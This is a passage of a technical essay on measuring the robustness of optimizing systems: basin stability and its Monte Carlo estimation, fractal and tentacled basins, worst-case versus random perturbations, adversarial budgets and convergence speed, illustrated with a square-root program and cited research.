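A drier climate raises the threshold. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 80 percent cover. Suppose a disturbance is equally likely to leave any cover from 0 to 100 percent. If the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the forest's basin stability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, while the linear measure stays at −0.8. At a threshold of 0.8 the forest state disappears, without any earlier change in the linear measure. The contrast is unusually clear because the model switches abruptly between growth and decline, but Menck and colleagues report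 that the same effects can occur in a damped, driven pendulum.

Their second example uses networks of 100 chaotic systems, called Rössler oscillators, that influence one another through links. Each oscillator has three variables and is linked to eight others on average. The target is synchrony, in which all the oscillators follow the same trajectory. The networks range from regular ones, where each oscillator is linked only to those near it on a ring, to random ones.

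A standard linear measure of stability, based on a ratio of two numbers calculated from the links, improves steadily as the networks become more random. Brains and power grids are considerably more regular than we would expect if evolution or designers had favoured networks that score well on this measure. Menck and colleagues found that basin stability instead declines roughly exponentially as networks become more random. They conjecture that real networks are a compromise between the two kinds of stability. Their simulations show that the two measures change in opposite directions, but not that this shaped any real brain or power grid.

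### Estimating the share by sampling

The usual way to estimate basin stability is Monte Carlo sampling, which means using random draws to approximate a quantity. One draws N states from the distribution, simulates each until it is clear where it ends up, and counts the number M that reach the target. The estimate is M/N. If the true share is p, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is

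√(p(1 − p)/N).

For the square-root program, 10,000 draws between −10 and 10 give a standard error of 0.005. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

This formula does not include the number of variables, so adding variables doesn't increase the number of simulations needed for a given error, though it may make each one slower. The networks of Rössler oscillators have 300 variables, but 500 draws were enough to keep the standard error below 0.023. Menck and colleagues drew each oscillator's variables from a fixed box, and found the same overall pattern when they used a smaller one.

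If every draw succeeds, the estimated share is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. Alvares and Banerjee instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probabilities of each possible number of successes. After 10,000 successes in 10,000 draws, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 0.9996 to 1.

### Very small shares

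An error of 0.005 is small relative to a share of 0.36 but is 5,000 times as large as a share of one in a million. For a small share p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), so it depends on the expected number of hits, Np. A share of 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about 10¹⁵ draws to produce one hit on average, which would take 36 years at a million simulations per second. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent would take a hundred times as long.

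Jammed packings show how quickly such shares arise. Soft spheres placed at random in a crowded box overlap and push one another apart until the forces balance. The state is the positions of all the spheres, and each arrangement in which they can come to rest is a target with its own basin.

Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026), in *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, tested how much of the state space plain sampling can measure. For a basin hit only once, the sampling error is as large as the estimate. With about two billion draws for 67 identical spheres, they hit more than ten million basins at least twice, and these account for over 98 percent of the state space. With 151 spheres, the basins hit at least twice covered only a little over 11 percent.

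This result depended on treating arrangements as the same if they differ only in which sphere is where. If the spheres were distinguishable, each basin would split into more than 10⁹⁴ separate basins, and two billion draws would not have landed in any of them twice.

A tiny share can be measured if it can be written as a product of moderate ones. Suppose fifty nested sets lead from the whole region down to the set of interest, each half the size of the one before. The share 2⁻⁵⁰ is then a product of fifty shares of one half. With 10,000 independent draws for each factor, the relative error is 1 percent per factor and about 7 percent for the product. This takes 500,000 draws in total, less than a billionth of the number that plain sampling needs for a single hit. The difficulty is drawing states from inside the smaller sets.

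*Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids* (Xu, Frenkel and Liu, 2011) solved this problem for packings with a random walk that never leaves the basin. The walk starts at the jammed packing and moves the disks or spheres by small random amounts. After each step, the computer relaxes the new arrangement and cancels the step if the result is a different packing.

An imaginary spring pulls the walk back towards its starting point. If the spring is very stiff, the basin's boundary hardly matters and one can calculate the effective volume that the walk covers. Xu and colleagues then loosened the spring in stages and measured how far the walk spread at each one. If the state has n coordinates, k is the stiffness of the spring, K is its highest value and u is the distance from the jammed packing, the volume V of the basin satisfies

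ln V = (n/2) ln(2π/K) + ln f + ½ ∫₀ᴷ ⟨u²⟩ₖ dk.

The first term is the volume under the stiffest spring if there were no boundary. The second term corrects for the boundary, and f is the fraction of that spring's bell-shaped distribution that lies inside the basin. The integral adds up the growth in volume as the spring loosens, using the average of u² at each stiffness. For packings of 8 to 16 disks, the results agreed closely with direct counts from up to 10⁸ random draws.

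*Turning intractable counting into sampling* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to three dimensions and up to 128 spheres. Each basin took 10 to 300 hours on 15 parallel threads, because checking each step of the walk requires a complete relaxation.

In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016), the same group started from a ball that fits inside the basin and whose volume they could calculate. They ran a series of walks, each with a different pull towards the centre or push away from it, so that neighbouring walks covered overlapping regions. The overlaps let them work outwards from the volume of the ball to that of the basin. In disordered packings of 32 spheres, most of the basin's volume was at distances from the centre where only about one point in 10³⁰ belonged to the basin, so random draws at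 those distances would practically never have hit it.

All these methods rely on the computer relaxing each arrangement to the right packing, which is the one reached by steepest descent, a method that always moves directly downhill in energy. A packing's basin is the set of states that steepest descent takes to it. To save time, many researchers had used faster optimization programs that take a different path. *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani, 2024) showed that, in packings of more than about 64 disks, two popular programs almost never took a random start to the right packing.

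The errors made smooth basins look fragmented. They also inflated the measured volumes of the basins tested, which were larger than average because random draws tend to land in large basins. Suryadevara and colleagues also question how reliable earlier findings about basin shape are, including those in the 2016 paper. They recommend a more accurate equation solver, which is slower than the fast programs but practical for about 1,000 particles.

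The square-root program has a simple version of the same problem. Under steepest descent in continuous time, an estimate can never cross 0, so every positive start reaches +√2. With steps of 0.01, a start at 6 jumps across 0 and reaches −√2. For starts drawn between −10 and 10, the basin stability of +√2 is 0.5 in the continuous process and 0.36 in the program, and both values are correct because these are different systems.

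### Fractal and riddled basins

Even an accurate simulation rounds its numbers, and near the edge of a basin a rounding error can send a trajectory to the wrong target. If the edge is a smooth curve, the share of starting points at risk is proportional to the size of the error, ε. If the edge is fractal, with detail at every scale, the share may be proportional to ε^α with α below 1. With α = 0.1, halving the share at risk would require an error about a thousand times smaller.

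Schultz and colleagues tested basin stability on a driven pendulum with four main attractors, two where it rotates and two where it swings back and forth. The edges of their basins are so tangled that a start near an edge could lead to any of the four. The researchers simulated the same 50 starts several times, keeping a different number of digits in every calculation each time, up to 16. Some starts ended at different attractors depending on the precision.

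The estimated shares were much more reliable. With 1,000 draws, most lower-precision estimates were within one standard error of the 16-digit estimate, with no systematic trend. This is plausibly because rounding moves roughly as many trajectories into a basin as out of it. One can therefore estimate how often the pendulum will end up rotating without being able to predict what it will do from a particular start.

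Riddled basins are a harder case. A basin is riddled if every disk, however small, contains a set of positive size outside the basin. Such a basin can still have positive size, so its basin stability is well defined, but no point in it is surrounded by a safe region. Basins are intermingled if any region that contains a positive amount of one also contains a positive amount of each of the others.

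Schultz and colleagues studied a simple rule for moving points in a plane that has three attractors with intermingled basins. When they changed the numerical precision, the estimated shares differed by up to 50 percent from the values at 16 digits, again with no systematic trend. In a smaller region with no attractor, they differed by up to about 20 percent. Close to one attractor, where that attractor's basin takes up nearly all the space, the differences were mostly within one standard error.

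Taking more draws doesn't remove rounding error. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at a lower precision. If the two estimates differ by less than the standard error, rounding probably has no significant effect. The pendulum estimate passes this check, but the estimate for the intermingled basins fails it, and the standard error alone greatly understates its uncertainty.

### Basins with thin arms

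Some researchers have tried to avoid sampling the whole state space by measuring how far a basin extends around its attractor and treating it as a compact shape of that size. Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, showed how badly this can fail in the ring of oscillators mentioned earlier. The state of each oscillator is an angle θ, its phase, which shows how far it is through its cycle. Each one adjusts its phase in response to its two neighbours:

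dθᵢ/dt = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

The ring can settle with all its phases equal or into a twisted state, in which the phase changes by the same amount from each oscillator to the next and makes q full turns around the ring. With 83 oscillators, the states with q from −20 to 20 are stable, which gives 41 attractors.

Two earlier measurements of their basins had disagreed. One, based on random draws from the whole state space, implied that basin size falls with q in proportion to e^(−kq²), where k is a constant. The other was based on how far each state can be pushed before it leaves its basin, and used that distance to set the size of a hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. It implied that basin size falls in proportion to e^(−4|q|).

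Zhang and Strogatz first checked whether they had enough random draws. The standard error does not depend on the number of dimensions, so they did not need the 10⁸³ points it would take to place ten along every direction of the state space. A million draws gave stable estimates for all states with |q| below 7, and the results clearly favoured e^(−kq²). Even ten million draws never reached a state with |q| above 8, because those basins are too small for plain sampling.

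They then pushed each twisted state in 1,000 random directions and recorded the distance at which each push first left the basin. For each state, these distances were fairly similar, which seemed to support the idea that the basins were compact. However, nearly all the random starts that reached a given state had begun much further from it than the exit distances. Hypercubes based on those distances would together fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space, although the basins fill practically all of it.

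The missing volume is in long, thin arms. As a push in a fixed direction gets larger, the system leaves its original basin, passes through others and often enters the original one again. In one test, Zhang and Strogatz changed every phase by a random amount of up to απ in either direction. Once α passed about 0.8, the chance of returning to the original state leveled off above zero.

Volume estimates based on exit distances therefore miss nearly all of the volume of these basins. They also get the basins' relative sizes wrong, because the distance to the edge and the volume of the arms shrink in different ways as |q| grows. Random draws from the whole space avoid both errors because they require no assumption about shape. But in a high-dimensional space almost all of them land far from any given attractor, so the resulting share measures how well the system tolerates huge perturbations and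 may be of little use for judging how it tolerates moderate ones.

Zhang and Strogatz argue that arms should be common in systems with many variables and few attractors. If every basin fitted into a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling the space of 83 oscillators would take at least 2⁸³ (about 10²⁵) basins. The system has only 41, so the boxes would have to be about 96 percent as wide as the space on average. The basins must therefore somehow extend across almost the whole space, and Zhang and Strogatz consider arms the least constrained way to do so. The argument rules out small compact basins but does not by itself prove that arms exist.

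*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) gave the first rigorous proof for a closely related ring, in which a neighbour's influence keeps increasing with the phase difference instead of following a sine curve. As the number of oscillators n grows, the share of the state space that belongs to the state with q turns approaches √(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n), provided q is not much larger than √n. For 10,000 oscillators and q = 0, this share is 1.4 percent. Groisman's other formulas show that little of this share is near the attractor. The distances below are straight-line distances, with phases in radians.

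| Distance from the attractor, for 10,000 oscillators and q = 0 | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Radius of the largest ball that fits inside the basin | 2.2 |
| First exit in a typical direction | 52 |
| Typical point in the basin | 181 |

The ring in this proof survives every push shorter than 2.2 but only 1.4 percent of uniform draws from the whole space. Groisman also proves that, if phases can wrap around, almost every straight line from an attractor enters and leaves every basin infinitely many times, and the share of the line in each basin equals that basin's volume. It is still unknown whether these results about shape also hold for the sine version.

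High-dimensional basins do not always have arms. *Rare but stable* (2026) tested a model of swarmalators, oscillators that also move around, in which each one influences all the others. As the random kicks grew, the chance of returning to the original state fell to zero, so the basins had no arms beyond a small core. The paper attributes the ring's arms to its local links, which let distant parts of the ring settle separately.

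The same paper found that the ring's arms offer little protection from further disturbance. When the ring started from a random point far from its eventual attractor, a small second kick changed which state it reached about half the time. Basin stability counts such a start as a full success, because it assumes nothing else disturbs the system on the way back.

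## Worst-case perturbations and how they differ from random ones

Basin stability is an average, so it can be close to 1 even if a small push in one particular direction would take the system out of its basin. Two distances describe the extremes. The smallest critical perturbation is the shortest distance from the target set to a state outside the basin, and the largest tolerated perturbation is the greatest distance from the target set to a state inside it. Researchers had already used the smallest critical perturbation under several names. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) added the largest tolerated perturbation as its counterpart.

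For the square-root program with a step size of 0.01 and +√2 as its only target, the nearest state outside the basin is 0, so the smallest critical perturbation is √2, or about 1.41. The outer intervals of the basin come arbitrarily close to −√52, which is 8.63 away from √2. The program therefore tolerates every push shorter than 1.41 and no push of 8.63 or more. Between these lengths, the result depends on the push's direction and exact length.

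The smallest critical perturbation gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, compare it to the highest bullet energy that a bulletproof vest is certain to stop. The largest tolerated perturbation is much weaker evidence of robustness, because it shows only that the system can recover from at least one state at that distance.

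### Why the two distances can be far apart

A basin can be narrow in one direction and long in another. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of dynamical systems*, give an example with one variable:

dx/dt = x(x − 1/ε)(x + ε), with ε between 0 and 1.

The system settles at 0 from every starting point between −ε and 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the smallest critical perturbation is 0.1 and the largest tolerated one is 10. With ε = 0.01, they are 0.01 and 100, so lowering ε makes the system more fragile by the first measure and more robust by the second.

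In another of their examples, the basin is shaped like a flower with seven petals. The petals reach a distance of 2 + ε from the target at the centre, but the gaps between them come within ε of it. If ε is tiny, the basin fills about 37.5 percent of the smallest circle enclosing it. Basin stability over that circle would be about 0.375, even though a push only slightly longer than ε can move the system out of the basin.

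The smallest critical perturbation can also depend on states outside the basin that hardly matter. If the program's target includes both roots, almost every start within √52 of 0 succeeds, but a start at exactly 0 stays there. Because of that single point, the smallest critical perturbation is 1.41. Without such isolated points, it would be √52 − √2, or 5.80. Random draws practically never land on exactly 0, so an estimate from sampling would be close to 5.80.

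Krakovská and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the target is a circle of radius 1 with an unstable resting state at its centre. The centre is the nearest outside state, at a distance of 1. Including it in the target raises the distance to 2, although the system behaves as before.

Ruling out some perturbations can have an even larger effect. In the one-variable example, the smallest critical perturbation rises from ε to 1/ε if only upward pushes can occur. For the square-root program, it rises from 1.41 to 3.78.

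One can also measure the distance to the edge of the basin from the current state instead of the target. Krakovská and colleagues call this distance "precariousness", although a higher value means more safety. In the main interval of the program's basin, from 0 to 5.20, it is greatest at 2.60. It falls by almost half as an estimate converges from 2.60 to √2.

### Searching for the smallest critical perturbation

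Morr and colleagues estimate the smallest critical perturbation from the same random starting points used to estimate basin stability. Their estimate is the distance from the target to the nearest starting point that fails to reach it. They used 100,000 starting points for each setting of models with two or three variables. They warn that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the method impractical for large systems.

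Klinshov and colleagues search along the edge of the basin instead. The search first moves away from the target in some direction until it leaves the basin, then finds the edge by repeatedly halving the gap between a state inside and a state outside. From there, it moves along the edge towards the target. At each point it approximates the edge by a flat surface, finds the place on that surface closest to the target, and takes a step towards that place. It stops when no neighbouring point on the edge is closer to the target. The method requires a smooth edge. For fractal edges, they suggest taking random steps and keeping only those that reduce the distance to the target.

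They tested the search on a pendulum with slight friction and a constant driving force, which can either rest at an angle or rotate forever. Similar equations describe generators in a power grid, where the resting state corresponds to running in step with the grid. The smallest push that makes the pendulum rotate is in the direction of the force when the force is below about 0.15 in their units, and in the opposite direction when it is above that. Basin stability did not reflect this change, because at every force they tested, the pendulum survived a larger share of random pushes against the force than of random pushes along it.

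Any critical push that such a search finds takes the system to the edge of its basin, so the smallest critical perturbation cannot be larger than that push. It may be smaller, because the search can stop at a local minimum, a point on the edge that is closer to the target than its neighbours but not the closest of all. In the square-root program, a search upwards from √2 finds the edge at √27, a distance of 3.78. Finding the smaller distance, 1.41, requires searching downwards as well.

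Klinshov and colleagues reduce this risk by following the minima as they gradually change the system. For a network, they begin with all the links switched off, so they can find the edge for each unit separately. They then strengthen the links in small steps and start each new search from the previous minima. In networks of up to 100 units, they found that strengthening the links at first makes a unit harder to knock out of its resting state, but beyond a certain strength, further strengthening makes the unit more vulnerable to negative pushes.

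They also estimate how much repeated searches from random starts reduce the chance of having missed a closer minimum. With 21 variables, if the new starts are as far beyond the known minimum as the hidden one is below it, each search reduces that chance about a thousandfold. But each search must start from a random point that fails, and such points can be extremely rare when there are many variables.

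A lower bound requires a proof that covers every shorter push. One can be built from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory in some region until the system reaches its target. For the square-root program, (x² − 2)² is such a function. It is below 4 for every start between 0 and 2, and it falls at each step until the estimate reaches √2. The estimates also stay positive, so they never reach 0, where the function equals 4. The program must therefore tolerate every push shorter than 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The true value, 1.41, lies between this lower bound and the 3.78 found by the upward search. Klinshov and colleagues note that there is often no practical way to construct a Lyapunov function for a particular system.

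### The minimal seed of turbulence

*An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability* (Kerswell, Pringle and Willis, 2014) reviews a different search, which works even for systems with hundreds of thousands of variables. It is mainly used on fluids. Water flowing smoothly through a pipe can damp out small disturbances, but a stronger disturbance sets off turbulence. The minimal seed is the disturbance with the least kinetic energy among those on the verge of setting off turbulence.

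The search fixes the size of the initial disturbance and looks for the one that takes the system furthest from its resting state after a set time. It starts from a guess and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the disturbed system forwards to the end of the set time.
2. Run a related set of equations backwards, to calculate how each small change to the initial disturbance would affect the final distance.
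3. Change the disturbance in the direction that increases the final distance most.
4. Rescale the disturbance to its original size.

When the final distance stops increasing, researchers raise the permitted size and search again. A sudden jump in the final distance shows that the disturbance has pushed the system out of the basin. For example, the square-root program returns to √2 after any push shorter than 1.41, so the final distance is 0. A downward push just over 1.41 sends it to −√2, and the final distance jumps to 2.83.

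In a simulated pipe ten radii long, at a Reynolds number of 2,400 (a standard measure of how strongly a flow is driven), the search located the critical energy to within 1 percent. The most effective disturbances it found just below that energy died out, and one just above it led to turbulence. The minimal seed is concentrated in a small part of the pipe, so it can be strong there without exceeding the limit on total energy. It then spreads out and grows through three known mechanisms, each preparing the flow for the next.

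An analysis of tiny disturbances would not have found this seed. In a two-variable example that Kerswell and colleagues work through, the tiny disturbance that grows most over a long time points at 48 degrees to the horizontal axis, whereas the minimal seed points at 90 degrees.

The energy at which the search first finds turbulence is again only an upper bound. Kerswell and colleagues think no formal test is ever likely to confirm that a search has found the best disturbance overall, so researchers restart the search from very different guesses and compare results between groups. For flow between two sliding plates, two groups that used different algorithms and different measures of turbulence found similar minimal seeds. The turbulence in these pipe simulations probably dies out after a very long time. If so, every start belongs to the basin of the smooth flow, the edge is not a boundary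 between basins, and the search finds the smallest disturbance that causes a long period of turbulence.

### The gap for a flat boundary

Random pushes may have to be much longer than worst-case ones to make a system fail. Suppose, for example, that a system has n variables and the edge of its basin is flat, at a distance d from the target. An adversary, someone who chooses the perturbation to make the system fail, pushes straight at the edge and needs a push of length d.

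A random push of length r crosses the edge only if its component perpendicular to the edge is greater than d. Call this component r·u, where u is the matching component of an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. The squares of the arrow's n components add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so u² averages 1/n. When n is large, u approximately follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that r·u exceeds d is then about

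1 − Φ(d√n / r),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. An adversary needs a length of 1 if d = 1, but random pushes in 10,000 dimensions have to be far longer.

| Length of random push | Probability of crossing the edge |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 10⁻²³ |
| 50 | 2.3 percent |
| 100 | 16 percent |
| 1,000 | 46 percent |

The probability never rises above one half, because half of all directions lead away from the edge.

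Random tests are especially likely to miss failures when the push length r is only slightly above the smallest critical length d. Klinshov and colleagues estimate that, for a smooth edge and n variables, the share of random pushes that fail grows in proportion to (r − d)^((n−1)/2) just above d. With three variables, doubling r − d doubles the share of failures. With 101 variables, it multiplies the share by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so random tests would show almost no failures for some distance above d.

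The same relation holds for image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. The set of pictures with the same label has an edge, as a basin does, even though a classifier need not move towards a target over time. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, studied a simple classifier whose edge is flat. With 2,500 dimensions, it tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case perturbation.

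Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to curved edges, provided the curvature is small enough. They proved that a push in a random direction has to be about √n times as long as the shortest critical push. An adversary who can combine only m randomly chosen directions needs a push about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one, so if m is 1 percent of n, the push must be about ten times the minimum. In tests on four neural networks, with 1,000 images each, the average lengths were within 10 percent of this prediction.

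The gap can be much smaller for other shapes. If the basin is a ball centred on the target, random and worst-case pushes cross the edge at the same length. If the basin is a cube in 10,000 dimensions with every face at a distance of 1, about half of random pushes of length 25 leave it. Each such push has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of crossing any particular face, but the cube has 20,000 faces. For Groisman's ring of 10,000 oscillators, the edge is about 24 times as far away in a typical direction as at its closest point.

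### Grading systems by the adversary they withstand

These differences suggest grading an optimizing system by the strongest adversary it can withstand. A commenter on Flint's essay attributed a related idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to the commenter, Dennett distinguishes several types of perturbation, such as random and adversarial ones, and regards a system as more agentic if it can withstand more types. The commenter thought the source might be *The Intentional Stance* but was unsure, so it is safer to credit the typology to the comment than to Dennett.

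A system that withstands every adversarial push up to a certain length also withstands every random push up to that length, but the reverse is not true. The adversarial limit is therefore more informative than a count of perturbation types, which ignores how the types are related.

The main argument for this grading is that it doesn't require anyone to know how likely each perturbation is. It also suits a system whose surroundings contain an opponent looking for weaknesses, since the frequency of a fatal push under random draws is a poor guide to how often an opponent will choose it. If there is no opponent, a system that fails only after one extremely precise push may run safely for years, but the grading would still rank it below a system that fails after slightly larger pushes in every direction. Kerswell and colleagues suggest restricting the search for the worst perturbation to disturbances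 that an experimenter could produce.

A worst-case measure has to limit the adversary's perturbations. An adversary who could put a system in any state would push every one of Flint's systems out of its basin, so they would all get the same grade. The choice of limit affects which system ranks higher.

Suppose systems A and B each have 10,000 variables and a target where every variable is zero. A leaves its basin when the sum of its variables exceeds 100, and B leaves when its first variable exceeds 1. The table gives the limits an adversary must exceed.

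| What the budget limits | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the push | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change to any variable, if all can change | 0.01 | 1 |
| Size of the change, if only one variable can change | 100 | 1 |

The two systems are equally robust if the budget limits the perturbation's total length. B is a hundred times as robust as A against an adversary who can change every variable slightly, and a hundredth as robust against one who can change a single variable by a large amount.

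A budget can also limit how many parts of a system the adversary may disturb. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) reports a test on a network of 81 units whose normal state is synchrony. On average, random disturbances had to affect about 60 units at once before the chance of recovery fell below 10 percent. A targeted attack might need far fewer, a question the paper leaves to later work.

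Which of two systems tolerates the larger perturbation can also depend on whether perturbations are measured by distance or by energy. Suppose it takes a kick of 1 metre per second to knock an 8-kilogram ball out of its valley, and 2 metres per second to knock a 1-kilogram ball out of another. The light ball withstands the larger change in velocity, but knocking it out takes only 2 joules of energy, compared with 4 for the heavy ball.

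### Repeated pushes

An adversary may also be able to push more than once. Yu and Wang (2026), in *From Flows to Maps*, study the "intensity" of an attractor, the largest push an adversary can apply indefinitely without being able to force the system out of its basin.

Between 0 and √2, each step of the square-root program raises the estimate x by 0.08x − 0.04x³. This correction is largest at x = 0.82, where it is 0.044. An adversary who subtracts less than 0.044 after every step can never move the estimate below 0.82, but one who subtracts slightly more eventually forces it down to 0. The intensity is therefore 0.044 per step, although the program tolerates a single push of up to 1.41.

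With a step size of 0.05, the program corrects the estimate faster and its intensity rises to 0.22 per step. But the smallest critical single push falls to 1.23, because pushing the estimate up to √7 now makes the next step land on 0. The larger step size helps against an adversary who pushes after every step but hurts against one who pushes once.

Yu and Wang prove that, for small time steps, the intensity per step divided by the length of the step approximates the intensity of the corresponding continuous-time process. If the program's step size counts as the length of its time step, both versions have an intensity of 4.35 per unit of time. They therefore rank equally if the adversary's budget is per unit of time, but the version with the larger step size ranks higher if the budget is per step.

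With a step size of 0.01, worst-case pushes of 0.05 per step are enough to force the estimate from √2 to 0, but this takes about 100 downward pushes in a row. If each push were random, with up and down equally likely, the probability that the next 100 would all go down would be about one in 10³⁰.

### Limits on knowledge and description length

A short push that causes failure can be hard to find. Suppose system A instead fails when a sum with an irregular pattern of plus and minus signs exceeds 100. An adversary who knows all 10,000 signs still needs a push of length only 1. One who knows 100 of them can push just those variables, each by 1 in the right direction, for a length of 10. One who knows a single sign needs a push of length 100. In general, an adversary who knows m signs and uses this strategy needs a length of √(n/m), the same factor that Fawzi and colleagues found for an adversary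 with m random directions.

A limit on description length works in a similar way. The best push against the original system A raises every variable by just over 0.01, which is easy to describe. In the changed system, with its irregular signs, describing the best push exactly takes about 10,000 bits, although the push itself is no longer than before. The changed system would therefore rank well above the original under a limit of a few hundred bits, although the two would rank equally if only the push's length were limited.

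Researchers have also used description length to measure intelligence. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which averages a system's expected reward over many environments, weighting an environment of complexity K by 2⁻ᴷ. One could weight perturbations in the same way. But the paper also mentions a recurring objection that such weights do not actually measure an environment's difficulty. The same problem applies to perturbations, since "set every memory register to zero" is a very short description of a change that would disable almost any computer.

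## How fast a system converges

The basin and the tolerated perturbations determine where a system ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Replying to the commenter who proposed grading performance by speed as well as robustness, Flint suggested a test for an AI system that joins a person pursuing a goal. Under this test, the AI is aligned in one sense if it leaves their joint target unchanged and affects only how quickly or robustly they reach it.

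A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* gave another reason to include speed. If a score ignores time and resources, the highest-scoring algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best one. Yudkowsky answered in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) that a measure of intelligence should divide optimization power by the resources used.

Yudkowsky used "optimization power" to mean a total number of bits. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes reserving the term for bits per unit of time, since power in physics is energy per unit of time. The research group Dovetail follows this usage on its reference page *Optimization*, which lists bits, power and robustness as separate measures of strength. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair had also tried defining power as the rate at which utility changes. This definition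 fails because utility has no fixed unit. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the rate by ten without changing the agent's choices. Bits avoid the problem because they depend only on how states rank and how probable they are.

### Speed near the target

Close to √2, the slope that the square-root program follows is 16 times the error, so a step of size s multiplies the error by 1 − 16s. With a step size of 0.01, the factor is 0.84. Each halving of the error counts as one bit, so the program gains log₂(1/0.84), or 0.25 bits, per step and needs about 80 steps to gain 20 bits. With a step size of 0.05, the factor is 0.2, so the program gains 2.3 bits per step and needs 9 steps to gain 20 bits.

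At a step size of 0.0625, the factor is zero, and the error after each step is roughly the square of the error before it. The number of correct bits then roughly doubles with every step, so the program's speed can't be described by a single number of bits per step. Larger steps overshoot the root, so convergence slows again.

For a system with several variables that moves in continuous time, researchers approximate the motion near a resting state with a matrix J, which turns a small deviation into its rate of change. The real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the rates at which deviations grow or shrink in particular directions. If λ is the largest of these real parts, the resting state attracts small deviations when λ is negative, and Morr and colleagues define the characteristic return time as

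−1/λ.

In the long run, every deviation shrinks to at most 37 percent of its size during each return time. The forest in the earlier example has a λ of −0.8, so its return time is 1.25, regardless of how close it is to its threshold.

The return time depends only on the slowest direction, while the number of bits per unit of time depends on all directions. Suppose one system has eigenvalues −1 and −1, and another has −1 and −9. Both have a return time of 1, but the area covered by a small cloud of starting states shrinks by 2.9 bits per unit of time in the first system and by 14.4 bits in the second. Even so, a typical start takes about as long to come within a small distance of the target in the second system as in the first.

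### Moving away before returning

A return time describes the end of a recovery. At the beginning, a system may move further from its target even if it is certain to return. *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems* (2025) credits Neubert and Caswell with the term "reactivity" for the fastest rate at which a small deviation can grow at the start. With ordinary straight-line distance, reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If reactivity is negative, every small deviation starts to shrink immediately. The maximal amplification is the largest factor by which a deviation ever grows.

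*Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) compares two systems of the form

dx/dt = −x + by, dy/dt = −y,

with b = 0.5 in one and b = 12 in the other. In both, y decays by itself and pushes x upwards while it lasts.

| Measure | b = 0.5 | b = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Return time | 1 | 1 |
| Reactivity | −0.75 | 5 |
| Maximal amplification | 1 (no growth) | 4.4, after about one return time |

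If both systems start at x = 0 and y = 1, the second takes 3.8 units of time to get back to its original distance from the target. By then the first has covered more than 95 percent of the distance to the target. Both rules of motion are linear, so a system can behave this way without complicated feedback.

Reactivity depends on how one measures distance. If an observer records y in a unit 24 times smaller, its value becomes 24 times as large, and the system with b = 12 becomes the system with b = 0.5. Its reactivity falls from 5 to −0.75, but its return time is still 1. *A framework for studying transients in marine metapopulations* (2021) studies groups of linked local populations. Its examples show that, even with fixed units, reactivity differs depending on whether one adds up the deviations of the local populations or takes the straight-line distance.

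### Convergence time after a large perturbation

For larger perturbations, Morr and colleagues measure convergence time, the time a system takes to come within a chosen distance ε of its target. With a step size of 0.01, the square-root program takes 79 steps to come within 2⁻²⁰ of √2 when it starts from 1, and about 260 when it starts from one millionth. Near 0, each step raises the estimate by 8 percent, so starting ten times closer to 0 adds another 30 steps.

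The longest convergence time over this basin is therefore infinite, as it is for many smooth systems. A trajectory that starts exactly on the edge of a basin typically stays there and never reaches the target. One that starts very close to the edge stays near it for a long time before moving away. The more strongly the edge repels nearby states, the shorter this delay. Starting ten times closer to the program's outer edge, √52, adds only about 1.4 steps.

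To get a finite number, Morr and colleagues take the median number of steps over randomly chosen starts. For starts spread evenly between 0 and 2, the program's median is 79 steps, because starts between 1 and 2 take at most that long and starts below 1 take at least that long. Another measure, the finite-time basin stability, is the fraction of starts that converge by a given deadline. With these starts, the program's basin stability is 1, but its finite-time basin stability is about 0.5 for a deadline of 79 steps and above 0.99 for a deadline of 150.

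The median convergence time can fall without the system recovering any better. Morr and colleagues studied a model of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, and gradually increased the flow of fresh water into it. The median convergence time to the current's strong state rose at first, then fell sharply just before that state disappeared. They suggest that the basin was shrinking towards the target and no longer included the starting points that took longest to converge. A measure of speed averaged over a basin should therefore be reported with the basin's size.

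Morr and colleagues also introduced convergence pace, which divides convergence time by the initial distance from the target, to make perturbations of different sizes comparable. As with a runner's pace in minutes per kilometre, a higher value means slower movement. But when errors shrink by a constant factor, the time depends on the logarithm of the distance, so dividing by the distance inflates the pace for small perturbations. The program takes 56 steps from 1.4, a pace of about 3,900 steps per unit of distance, and 79 steps from 1, a pace of only 191.

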